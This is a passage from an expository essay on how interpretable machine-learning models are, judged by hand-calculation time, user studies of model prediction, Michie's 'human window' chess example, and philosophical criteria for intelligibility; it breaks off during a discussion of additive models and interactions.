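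A calculator doesn't reduce the number of operations in a model. Even if a person could do one operation per second, the million-weight network would take 23 days and the language model 6,300 years. A programmable calculator could run the whole model, but then the human reproduction time would be a few seconds for every model. The measure is only useful if the person carries out the steps, so a claim about reproduction time has to state which aids the person may use.

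Writing down intermediate results can save a person more time than using a calculator. Twenty steps of the rule $x_{k+1}=4x_k(1-x_k)$ take ten minutes if the person writes down each result, but working through the fully expanded expression for $x_{20}$ would take almost exactly a year without rest.

People also make mistakes. If the chance of a slip is $p$ at each operation, and slips are independent, then the chance of getting through $n$ operations without one is

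$$(1-p)^n.$$

A person who averages one slip per hundred operations has a 90% chance of working the ten-operation formula without error, but only a 13% chance with the 100-term linear model. For an even chance with the million-weight network, they could average only one slip in about 2.9 million operations. Some slips do no harm because they affect a term that hardly matters, and a person can catch others by doing the work twice. But long hand calculations do go wrong, as William Shanks's calculation of π did. He published 707 decimals in 1873 after years of work, and in the 1940s D. F. Ferguson found that they were wrong from the 528th onwards.

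Rounding can spoil an answer even if the person makes no mistakes. On average, the rule above doubles any small error at each step, so twenty steps multiply it by about a million. On a calculator that keeps ten digits, the result then has about four correct digits left, and after about 33 steps it has none. More steps therefore require more digits, and without a calculator more digits make each operation slower.

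### Models made for adding up

Some models are designed to be quick to work by hand. Doctors have long used point scores, in which each risk factor is worth a small whole number of points. The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke. A 78-year-old with high blood pressure and diabetes scores three. In the 2001 study that introduced the score, the stroke rate at three points was about six per hundred patients per year without drugs to prevent clots.

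We can see what the whole numbers save by starting from logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes. It calculates a weighted sum of the inputs, $s = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$, and turns it into a probability:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose the inputs are yes-or-no facts, coded as 1 or 0, and three of the fitted weights are 0.72, 0.65 and 1.48. Dividing each by 0.7 and rounding gives 1, 1 and 2 points. The person then only has to add the points for the factors that are present. They don't have to calculate the exponential either. CHADS₂ has only seven possible totals, from zero to six, so its designers could work out the risk for each in advance and print a table for users to consult.

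Rounding a model's weights changes its predictions a little, and the errors from rounding each weight can add up. Some methods therefore search directly for the best whole-number weights instead of rounding the weights of a finished model.

*Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* (2016) describes what clinicians asked of such a model. In the test, a patient draws a clock face with a digital pen, and doctors use the drawing to help detect cognitive problems. Existing manual scoring systems had 8 to 15 rules on average, each using one or two features of the drawing, so the researchers aimed for fewer than 20 features and a few simple operations. They also prioritized features that a clinician could verify by eye. The table of reproduction times leaves out this step because it assumes that the person already has the inputs, but a score that takes a minute to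 add up is still slow to use if one of its inputs takes an hour to measure.

### Timing people at work

Ten seconds per operation is an assumption, but researchers have also timed people working models by hand. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high-school education. Each worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The models used artificial data with meaningless variable names, so participants could not rely on subject knowledge. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a form that took them through each multiplication and addition.

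Participants first had to say whether the model's output was yes or no. They then had to say, without another form to fill in, what the output would be after a small change to the input. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
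| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns, so the scores for the network overstate how many people worked out the answer. If everyone who failed to work it out guessed, a score of 60% means that only about 20% of people worked it out. By the same calculation, 27% worked out the regression and 54% the tree. After the change to the input, answers about the network were statistically indistinguishable from guesses.

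Some participants spent more than 30 minutes on a network. With five inputs, such a network takes about 40 multiplications, additions and comparisons, so half an hour is about 45 seconds per operation. Ten seconds per operation is therefore optimistic for an untrained person who also has to read the instructions, and the times in the table are more likely too short than too long.

Friedler and colleagues tested whether the number of operations predicts how well people do. They counted operations, including steps such as looking up a value, by tracing a program as it ran each model. By this count, an answer five levels down a tree takes 17 operations and one ten levels down takes 32. As the count rose, people took longer, and their accuracy clearly fell for trees but showed no clear trend for the regression or the network.

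Friedler and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, because participants consistently failed on the largest networks. But only the networks had counts that high, so the experiment can't show whether length or model type caused the failures. The figure of 100 also can't be compared with the operation counts in the table above, because it counts a program's steps, which are smaller than a person's.

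A step count can overstate the work. The instructions on the logistic regression form were to calculate $1/(1+2.7^{-s})$ with a search engine and answer yes if the result was greater than 0.5. The result exceeds 0.5 exactly when $s$ is positive, so participants who noticed this could skip the last calculation and check the sign of $s$.

Operations also differ in how long they take. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured this for *decision sets*, which are lists of independent rules such as "if the patient is coughing and hoarse, give antibiotics or vitamins". They ran six experiments with 150 people each. The rules described the medicines or meals that suited imaginary aliens, so again nobody could use outside knowledge.

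The experiments varied the length of the decision set, the number of new concepts and the number of times the relevant terms appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that the reader has to treat as a unit, either defined under its own name or written out inside a rule. Participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said whether replacing one input would make a right suggestion wrong or the reverse.

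Going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine seconds, about one second per rule, presumably because readers can skip most rules that don't apply. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, or six per concept. Repeated terms made no statistically significant difference. Readers took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer the question about replacing an input than to make the plain prediction, depending on the experiment.

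Participants also took longer when a concept had its own name than when the rule spelled out its conditions, by 8 seconds in the meal experiments and 13 in the medical ones. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. The delay makes some sense if the reader has to look up the definition and then return to the rule. Names cause no such delay in calculating $x_{20}$, where each stands for a number the person has just written down. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether people do better with named concepts that are more familiar or appear more often.

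None of the three kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably took longer instead of making more mistakes. They also had to get a full set of practice questions right to be included, and only 367 of the 900 remained in the analysis. The response times, which come only from correct answers, therefore describe people who could already do this kind of reasoning, whereas Friedler and colleagues kept almost everyone who tried.

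### When people can see the formula

In ordinary use, people look at a model, form an impression and make a decision, and seldom work through it line by line. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied this in four experiments with 3,800 people. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one with all eight available inputs, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. For ordinary apartments, everyone saw the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

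In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve more. For each of the twelve, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model.

People who could see the two-input model guessed its predictions best, as simulatability would suggest, since the calculation takes only two multiplications and two additions. The weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, are also easy to remember. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen this model gave first estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, apparently because they had learned the weights.

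People who could see all eight weights were the least accurate at guessing the model's predictions, behind even those who saw no weights. The full calculation has 16 operations, which would take less than three minutes at ten seconds each. They could have got the right answer by spending that time on each apartment, but most evidently didn't. Users can therefore fail to simulate a model even when its human reproduction time is only a few minutes. The comparison between the eight visible weights and the other conditions was not originally planned, but the second experiment gave the same result.

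Simulating the model better didn't lead to better decisions. People with the visible two-input model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input model did. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate on average than their own estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model predicted far too high a price for it because of the weight it gave to bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and the difference disappeared.

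Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, half saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again corrected the model less when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when the message was shown. This supports the explanation and suggests that such a message could be a simple remedy.

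Visible weights can help some people find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the weights that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. They had time to study the model and were looking for its weaknesses, while the participants were pricing apartments for a flat payment of a few dollars. The experiments also used only one linear model, and the participants were laypeople.

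Two later experiments asked related questions but didn't repeat the original one. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), participants predicted the demand for bicycles. Seeing how the model used its inputs didn't significantly change their accuracy, which agrees with the apartment results. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who saw an explanation of a forecasting model adjusted its forecasts less, but those who received no explanation had the strongest sense of understanding the model. In the apartment study, by contrast, visible weights didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary cases.

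In the apartment study, "simulating" the model meant guessing its output, and much recent research uses the word this way. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given explanations of it. *Forward simulation* means predicting the output for a given input, and *counterfactual simulation* means predicting how the output will change when the input does. Neither requires the person to carry out the model's calculations, so even a network with billions of weights can score well. People can also predict a model's outputs well without an accurate idea of the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants with correct explanations predicted a system's decisions well, but only 12 of them could state its rule.

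To save money, researchers now often replace the human predictors with language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both humans and language models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations, to see how much the explanations help. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that language models can bypass the explanation. Such tests don't measure how long a person would need to work the model by hand.

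### Can a simulatable model be better than its user?

In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Matthew Barnett objects to defining an interpretable model as one a person can simulate, because such a model can be no more capable than a human. His example is Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move in a game by playing out many continuations, partly at random, and favouring moves that tend to win. A person who could simulate a strong program of this kind could play as well as it does by following its steps. People can't do this, so the definition would count the program as uninterpretable, even though programmers understand the method well.

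The objection overlooks the difference between a person who has the model and a person who doesn't. The apartment study is a counterexample. People without a model made larger errors on ordinary apartments than people with one, who made larger errors than the model itself. Yet the two-input model takes only four operations, so almost any of them could have worked through it in less than a minute. The model was more accurate because it had been fitted to records of many sales, which took far more data and computation than using it does. A commenter on Barnett's post similarly says that training could in theory discover a very simple model that is both superhuman and easy to step through, but adds that deep learning doesn't work this way.

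Barnett's objection does apply to a definition that only compares outputs. *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* defines a system as interpretable to a person, for a given input, if the system's output is close enough to the person's. If the person's output is the answer they would give without the model, no system much better than the person can count as interpretable. This problem arises because the definition leaves out the model's steps, which Lipton's definition requires the person to follow.

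A person with paper and unlimited time can carry out any computer program, so no program is more capable than they are. Barnett's conclusion is then true, but it doesn't rule anything out. Given 63,000 years per token, the person could simulate the 100-billion-weight network and produce exactly the same output. Barnett accepts in the comments that every algorithm can be simulated in this sense and says that he means something more practical.

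The objection has some force when there is a time limit. Suppose the game program plays out 1,000 random games of 200 moves before each of its own moves. At ten seconds per random move, a person would need 23 days to choose one move. The person would play as well as the program but would run out of time in any game with a clock. If every strong method for a task needs this much computation, then requiring a model to be simulatable in reasonable time limits how capable it can be. This has to be checked for each task, and it seems to be true of writing fluent text but is false of pricing those apartments.

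Barnett proposes a different test, *theory simulatability*. A person studies the algorithm for a few hours, gives back all the material, and then runs the algorithm with a pen and blank paper. Monte Carlo tree search passes because its rules are short, even though running it by hand may take a very long time. A large neural network fails because nobody can memorise its weights.

Barnett's test corresponds to Lipton's first subtype, the size of the model, and hand calculation corresponds to the second. The balanced tree with 1,024 leaves fails Barnett's test because few people could memorise its 1,023 tests, yet anyone who has it on paper can use it in under two minutes. Tree search, by contrast, can be described briefly but takes a long time to run. When commenters pointed out to Barnett that large decision trees would fail his test, he agreed that they are much less interpretable than small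 ones.

Another comment suggests combining length and running time by adding a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time, and taking the smallest total among programs that give the same result. This gives time too little weight for human purposes. With logarithms to base 2, ten operations add about 3 bits and 200 billion add about 38. A calculation that takes 63,000 years therefore adds only about 35 bits more than one that takes under two minutes, which is less than the size of two ordinary 32-bit network weights.

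## Following the steps and understanding the result

A person can carry out every step of a model without knowing why its result is right. It is also possible to understand a method completely but be unable to carry it out. Donald Michie, a British researcher in machine intelligence, found examples of both in a single chess ending.

### Four million chess positions

In this ending, one player has a king and queen and the other has a king and rook. The queen's side can force a win from almost any starting position, and chess masters usually do so against human opponents. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a program that plays the ending perfectly by looking up its moves in a table of about four million entries, each pairing a position with the best move. Thompson had a computer fill in the table by working backwards through the positions.

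As van Emden and Vellino point out in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, someone could print such a table like a telephone directory, which would make moves easy to look up. At 400 entries a page, it would run to 10,000 pages. If the positions are in order, a reader can find one by opening the book in the middle, seeing which half contains the position, and then halving that part in the same way, for about 22 steps in all. At ten seconds a step, this takes less than four minutes, so the human reproduction time is short. Someone who barely knows how the pieces move could play the ending perfectly.

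Michie described how strong players fared against the table in *The Creative Computer* (1984), written with Rory Johnston. At a conference in Toronto, the International Masters Hans Berliner (a former world correspondence chess champion) and Lawrence Day (the Canadian champion) played the queen's side while the program defended with the rook. Every position they faced was winning, but neither could win, even after many attempts. Players learn never to separate the king and rook in this ending, because the rook seems to need the king's protection, but the program repeatedly separated them. Berliner and Day wanted to know the idea behind its defence, but Thompson couldn't tell them because the table contains only positions and moves.

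Berliner and Day's defeat shows that two experts could watch perfect play at length without working out the reasons for it. It doesn't show that the table is hard to use, because they were playing against it and couldn't consult it. A player can learn some of those reasons with more time. Walter Browne, an American grandmaster, also failed against the program at first, but he studied the ending and won a second game with no moves to spare.

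The opposite extreme is a short program that contains the rules of chess and an instruction to try every line of play to the end. It is easy to understand and check, and its reason for each move is that the move wins against every possible reply. But nobody could carry it out. Even with only 20 choices per move for the queen's side and 10 for the rook's side, ten moves by each player would make about $10^{23}$ lines, and many wins in this ending take longer.

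Most of those lines keep returning to the same four million positions. A person who wrote down the result for each position could avoid most of the work and would end up with Thompson's table. Both programs therefore play equally well but differ in how much they store and how much they calculate.

### The human window

Michie's *human window* is the range of programs that a person can understand and carry out. In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) says that machine learning makes a program's information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver, and adds that users should also be able to understand it. The table and the full search are outside the window, for opposite reasons. Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of program that could be inside it.

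One kind starts from the table. For each move $m$, a programmer collects all the positions in which $m$ is the best move:

$$\text{pos}(m) = \{p \mid (p,m) \text{ is in the table}\}.$$

A learning program then looks for features that these positions share. If it finds some, a single rule ("if the position has these features, play $m$") can replace many entries. The rules take much less space than the table, but the player has to do some work to classify each position.

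The other kind starts from the search. A chess expert divides the ending into a series of subgoals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Rules determine which subgoal suits the current position, and the program searches only far enough ahead to reach it. Short searches involve far fewer lines because the number of lines multiplies with every move. With the numbers above, one search 12 moves deep has about $4\times10^{27}$ lines, while six searches of two moves each have 240,000 in total.

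| Program | Can a person understand its choices? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Table of positions and moves | No | Yes |
| Rules of chess and full search | Yes | No |
| Rules that match features to moves | Yes, if the features mean something to a player | Yes |
| Rules that match features to subgoals, with short searches | Yes | Yes, if the subgoals are few |

Van Emden and Vellino infer the last two rows from how the programs work, without testing the programs on players. At ten seconds a line, 240,000 lines would still take a month, so a person could use the subgoal program only by ignoring most moves. A subgoal helps a person decide which moves to ignore, since many plainly do nothing to drive a king to the edge. But a programmer could also divide the ending into thousands of tiny subgoals. A person could understand each one but not use so many, and van Emden and Vellino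 place such a program outside the window.

The difference matters whenever a person has to decide whether to trust a program's advice. Van Emden and Vellino imagine a grandmaster who is allowed to consult a computer during a game and already has a reasonably good move in mind. If the computer only displays a different move, the grandmaster will probably ignore it. A program inside the human window could also show the reasons for its move, which might change the grandmaster's mind.

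### A steel mill that its operators couldn't follow

Michie thought the human window mattered well beyond chess, and gave a steel mill as one example. In 1975 the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated hot-strip mill at IJmuiden. Such a mill flattens hot steel slabs by passing them through a series of rollers. Each roller has to turn faster than the one before, and errors in the speeds can bring the whole line to a very costly stop. Output fell with the new equipment, although the company had expected it to rise.

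According to *The Creative Computer*, consultants from the British Steel Corporation blamed the interface between the operators and the machine. The operators didn't fully understand the theory behind the control programs, and they stood back until something was clearly going wrong, when it was too late to avoid losing output. Some became so unsure of themselves that they left their control posts unmanned. In Van Emden and Vellino's slightly different version, operators were at first tempted to override the computer when it was working more accurately than they could. After learning to leave it alone, they failed to step in when they needed to.

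In both versions, the operators couldn't tell a good decision by the computer from a bad one. The control program may not have been the only cause, because the new mill also enclosed the steel strip, so the operators could no longer see what they were rolling. The consultants recommended putting operators in closer touch with the process and adding displays to help them understand the computer's decisions. We can't tell from these accounts how much each change would have helped.

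To supervise a control program, an operator needs to know roughly what it should do next, so that they notice when it does something else. They don't need to carry out its calculations, which the computer does faster.

### Seeing consequences without calculating

The philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that this ability makes a theory intelligible. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, reports their criterion that a representation is intelligible to the extent that a person can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculation.

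Newton's law of gravitation, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$, easily passes this test for a physicist. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. If both masses double as well, the force returns to its original value. The force always attracts and never reaches zero, however far apart the masses are. A physicist can see all of this without knowing the value of $G$.

Now suppose that someone fits a polynomial to measurements of the same force. To keep the example short, set $G$ and both masses to 1, so that the true force is $1/r^2$. For distances between 0.9 and 1.1, this polynomial is correct to within 0.001:

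$$10 - 20r + 15r^2 - 4r^3$$

No reader could guess from these four coefficients that doubling the distance divides the force by four. The polynomial doesn't have this property outside the range of the data. At $r=2$ it gives −2, a strong repulsion, whereas the true force is an attraction of 0.25.

A polynomial with 60 terms in the masses and the distance could be accurate over a wider range, but it would be harder still to read. If each term takes four multiplications, one output takes 299 operations, or about 50 minutes at ten seconds each. A patient person could do this. But to learn what happens when the distance doubles, they would have to calculate the output twice, because doubling $r$ multiplies terms containing $r$ by two and terms containing $r^2$ by four, with higher powers growing even more, and some of these terms are positive while others are negative. The two calculations would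 take about an hour and forty minutes and give the answer for only one pair of masses and one starting distance.

A formula with 60 terms can still be intelligible. If a model adds up 60 different inputs with positive weights, anyone can see that raising an input raises the output, and that the size of the increase doesn't depend on the other inputs. Calculating one output by hand still takes about 20 minutes. The polynomial is much harder to understand because its terms share the same three variables and partly cancel.

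De Regt and Dieks set a stricter standard than Michie. A person who knows the rules of chess understands what the full-search program does and why it prefers one move to another, but usually can't foresee which move it will choose or how the game will go. The subgoal program meets both standards, because a player who knows the current subgoal can expect the king to end up at the edge, even without knowing the exact moves.

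### Does this only measure the reader's skill?

A physicist can see at once from the formula what happens when the distance doubles, but someone who has forgotten what an exponent means cannot. The formula is the same for both, so one might object that the criterion measures only the reader's skill.

Interpretability always depends on who is reading, as do many other properties that people test successfully. A Finnish text is readable to people who know Finnish, and a teacher can find out who they are by asking questions about it. De Regt and Dieks accept this dependence in the title of their paper, *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. Models still differ in how interpretable they are to a given reader. The same physicist can foresee the consequences of Newton's law but not those of the 60-term polynomial, and Berliner and Day were far more skilled than most people who might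 want to understand the chess table.

Räz adds that grasping a model is not purely subjective. People must be able to teach and learn this grasp and verify it in one another, so a feeling of understanding is not enough. Another test Räz mentions, from the philosophical literature, is whether a person can reason about a representation, manipulate it, or use it to infer what would happen in other circumstances.

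This reply only partly answers the objection. If interpretability depends on the reader, a company could call its model interpretable because its engineers can predict what the model will do, even if the doctors who use it can't. Naming the audience makes such a claim testable, but someone still has to test it on that audience.

### Linear models and trees, by degrees

Researchers often treat linear models and small decision trees as standard examples of interpretable models. Räz argues that even these are interpretable only to a degree, and that people understand them in quite different ways. The argument is about what a model does over its whole range of inputs, not how it was trained or whether it is true of the world.

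In a linear model, each weight shows how strongly one input affects the prediction. The inputs don't interact, so a reader can consider them one at a time. Increasing an input by one unit also has the same effect everywhere, so a reader has to learn that effect only once. But Räz accepts Lipton's point that as inputs accumulate, a person may lose track of how they combine, despite understanding linear models in general. The apartment experiments fit this, since people who could see all eight weights of a linear model were the worst at guessing its predictions.

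Decision trees have none of these advantages. The output is constant within a region of inputs that lead to the same leaf, but it can jump by any amount at the border, so a reader can't infer the output in one region from the output in the next. People understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide the inputs into regions and then reading off the value in each. This works well when there are few questions, even if the data contain many variables, because a reader can ignore any variable that the tree doesn't use. But a tree without a size limit can match any finite set of data perfectly, including data from a function that nobody could understand. Räz concludes that trees are interpretable only when they are small, and that interpretability decreases gradually as they grow.

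Räz also looked for a mathematical property that would explain why both kinds of model are interpretable, but didn't find one. Trees are not generally linear, continuous or steadily increasing. The only functions in both families are constants, which are the easiest functions to understand but can't tell one case from another because they give the same output for every input.

Räz identifies four things that reduce interpretability: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. These factors don't combine into a single score, because a model can be better on one and worse on another. *Generalized additive models*, for example, add up a separate curve for each input. They allow complicated curves but no interactions, while other models allow some interactions but keep the curves simple. Even the degree of interaction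 isn't a reliable guide to interpretability, since a small decision tree can combine many inputs and still be easy to follow.

Newton's law shows how much depends on the way someone writes a function. The law multiplies the two masses and divides by the square of the distance, so all three inputs interact. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log F = \log G + \log m_1 + \log m_2 - 2\log r,$$

which is a linear model in the logarithms, with no interactions at all. This fits Räz's view that people grasp a function partly through the form in which they see it. It also means that the four criteria don't describe the function alone, any more than expression size does.

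Räz argues from examples and doesn't measure how well people understood the models. The examples make a good case against a sharp line between interpretable and uninterpretable models, but they don't show how quickly understanding falls as any of the four increases.

### A short formula without a mechanism

Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand something in the world, and discusses only the first. The second matters more to Rowan and Doostan, whose definition of interpretability requires a link to physical principles. They argue that researchers working on equation discovery confuse sparsity (having few terms) with interpretability.

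The formula they imagine for a loaded beam, $u = \lambda_1F - \lambda_2F^2$, passes de Regt and Dieks's test because anyone who knows what a parabola looks like can see that $u$ rises to a peak at $F = \lambda_1/(2\lambda_2)$ and then falls. For the beam, this would mean that beyond a certain force, pushing harder bends it less. An engineer would reject that prediction on physical grounds and avoid using the formula there. In the version about studying for an exam, the fall is much harder to dismiss, because a student who studies too long might do worse. The reader can foresee the fall in both cases, but needs to know something about beams or students to judge whether to believe it.

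Rowan and Doostan's second thought experiment concerns a substance in a moving fluid. Its concentration $c$ varies with time $t$ and position $x$, and a program that searches for short equations returns

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = -a\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial x} + b\,\frac{\partial^2 c}{\partial x^2} + k\,c - s\left|\frac{\partial c}{\partial x}\right|c.$$

The left side is the change over time, and $a$, $b$, $k$ and $s$ are fitted numbers. A specialist would recognise the first three terms on the right as the flow carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a chemical reaction. The last term is just as short, but it corresponds to no familiar process. Rowan and Doostan say that this term isn't interpretable unless someone can work out where it comes from, even if the equation predicts new data correctly.

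Yet a reader can see that, if $s$ is positive, this term removes the substance fastest where the concentration is high and changes steeply from place to place, and has no effect where the concentration is uniform. The reader therefore learns something useful from the short form about how the model behaves, but almost nothing about why the substance disappears. People may call either kind of knowledge an "interpretation", though the first concerns the equation's structure and the second its scientific content.

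Rowan and Doostan see some value in short equations because somebody may later derive them from known principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws. They see little hope of deriving the long nested formula of a neural network. Even for a short equation, a derivation can take a long time. Scientists knew the simple equations for ideal gases for decades without learning from them how molecules behave. Rowan and Doostan also doubt that a short equation helps much with purely empirical relations, such as how a particular material responds to force, because nobody expects to derive those.

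Oddly, under Rowan and Doostan's definition, a newly discovered fundamental law isn't interpretable, since there is nothing more basic from which to derive it. They accept this consequence, but many scientists would probably say that they understood such a law once they could predict what followed from it. Rowan and Doostan's examples show that a short formula can leave the mechanism unexplained, but they don't show that understanding always requires a mechanism.

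### Predicting algorithms that nobody could work by hand

If understanding a model means predicting what it will do, a person might understand even a very long one. Most people can predict how a large neural network will label clear photographs of cats and dogs, because they would choose the same labels themselves. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theory and tested it on social media feeds.

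According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm's behavior accurately if and only if it meets three conditions. It is *available* if the concept behind it comes readily to mind, *compact* if people can treat what it does as a single concept, and *aligned* if the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. The algorithm's length doesn't matter. All three conditions depend on the audience. An algorithm that finds posts permitted under American hate-speech law might be compact for a specialist in that law, but not for most users.

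In January 2026 Popowski and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one algorithm, with no description of the algorithm, and tried to work out what it was doing. They then practised by choosing which of two new posts it would rank higher, and learned after each choice whether they were right. Finally, they did the same task without feedback, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

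Five of the algorithms met all three conditions. Two of these were very simple and ranked posts by the number of likes or by date. The other three used machine-learning models to rate how toxic, factual or well written each post was. The remaining 20 algorithms failed at least one condition:

- Some were simple but not available, such as ranking posts by how many first-person pronouns they contained.
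- Others were not compact. One took the number of likes, subtracted twenty times the number of retweets, and divided by the number of views.
- Adding random noise to the number of likes made an otherwise simple ranking unaligned.

Participants predicted the first five algorithms correctly 85% of the time on average and the other 20 only 54% of the time. Even the hardest of the five had a higher accuracy (79.6%) than the easiest of the 20 (61.6%). Only meeting all three conditions made a statistically significant difference.

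This is good evidence that people can predict some algorithms without being able to carry them out. A person would need thousands of years to calculate a large language model's rating of one post, yet participants could usually tell which post the algorithm would rank higher. The pairs were probably easier than those in a real feed, since the researchers compared posts that the algorithm had ranked very differently. The posts were also all about politics, which Popowski and colleagues say probably made differences in toxicity and similar qualities easier to notice.

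The experiment is weaker evidence about short formulas because participants had to discover each algorithm from examples, which is much harder than using a rule that someone has explained. Anyone who knew that the feed put posts with the most first-person pronouns at the top could count the pronouns and be right almost every time. People who predicted this algorithm poorly therefore hadn't found the rule, and we don't know how well they would have done if they had been told it. Across all the algorithms, participants whose description completely matched the algorithm were right 97.5% of the time, so people who found the right rule had little trouble applying it.

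Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched the algorithm closely or completely, and 125 of these had one of the five algorithms that met all the conditions. Many others predicted well with a wrong theory. In the feed ranked by likes, a person who went by retweets, replies or views would have chosen the same posts, because these counts rose and fell with likes. One participant got 87% right by putting the shorter post first, although the algorithm ranked posts by the ratio of likes, retweets and views. That pattern might not have held for another set of posts, and the participant could not have known why the predictions had stopped working.

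Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that finding an algorithm's errors often requires knowledge of its internals. A person who predicts a model's toxicity rating by judging the post themselves will be right as long as the model's rating matches their own. When the model makes a mistake, their prediction will be wrong, and they will have had no reason to expect the mistake. A mill operator who knew only that the computer was supposed to keep the rollers at the right speeds would also have had no reason to expect its errors.

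## Whether a long model can be understood part by part

Finding a model's errors often means looking inside it, and a long model has too much inside for anyone to take in at once. A reader could still try to go through it piece by piece. The usual defence of long explanations has three premises:

1. A person can understand each part.
2. A person can understand how the parts combine.
3. Whoever understands both understands the whole.

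The first premise could mean that a person can understand any part they pick, or that one person can understand all of them. At a minute per part and 2,000 working hours a year, a person would need more than eight years to study a million parts, and by then would have forgotten most of them. With 20 parts this difference hardly matters, so a small model is better for testing the rest of the argument.

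### Twenty parts and 190 pairs

Twenty parts form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Whether a reader has to think about the pairs depends on how the model combines its parts. An *additive model* simply adds up its curves, one for each input:

$$y = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{20}(x_{20}).$$

If $x_1$ is a patient's age, raising it from 50 to 60 changes the output by $f_1(60)-f_1(50)$, whatever the other 19 inputs are. A reader can plot the 20 curves, study them one at a time and ignore all 190 pairs of inputs.

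Inputs *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together, which a separate curve for each drug cannot show. The table shows how many fitted numbers a model with 20 yes-or-no inputs contains.

| Interactions allowed | Fitted numbers | Numbers involving any one input |
|---|---|---|
| None (additive) | 21 | 1 |
| Between pairs of inputs | 211 | 20 |
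| Among any number of inputs | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |

Many of the possible interactions may be zero, but a reader has to check them or take someone's word for it.

Leaving out interactions makes some models very inaccurate. In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) fitted additive models to data generated from physics formulas. The additive model had an $R^2$ of 0.76 for torque, which is force times distance times the sine of an angle, and only 0.44 for the power that an accelerating charge radiates. Allowing pairs of inputs to interact raised these to 0.98 and 0.84 but made the models harder to read. Each pair needs a coloured map instead of a curve, and a reader may have to consider several maps together because they share inputs.

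### When a part depends on what else is in the model

Lipton's decomposability, which requires every part of a model to have an intuitive explanation, is close to the first premise. Lipton points out that the inputs must be understandable too, so even a linear model fails the requirement if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. He also warns that intuitive weights can be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune problems.

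An invented example shows how this happens. A flu vaccine has been given to 800 of 1,000 old people and 200 of 1,000 young people. It halves the risk of flu in both groups, from 20% to 10% among the old and from 4% to 2% among the young. In total, 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points, as though the vaccine caused flu. If the modeller adds age group as an input, the weight of vaccination becomes −6 points.

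Both versions of the model use the same data and have no interactions. A reader can therefore know exactly how a weight affects the output and still draw the wrong conclusion about the world from it, unless they also consider which inputs the modeller left out. Plotting the parts separately doesn't prevent this mistake.

### Rules that keep the parts separate

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar want models that allow interactions but that a reader can still understand part by part. They object that limits on size aren't based on how people analyse an expression. Drawing on research into human problem solving, they assume that people often split a complex expression into smaller ones, understand those, and use them to understand the whole.

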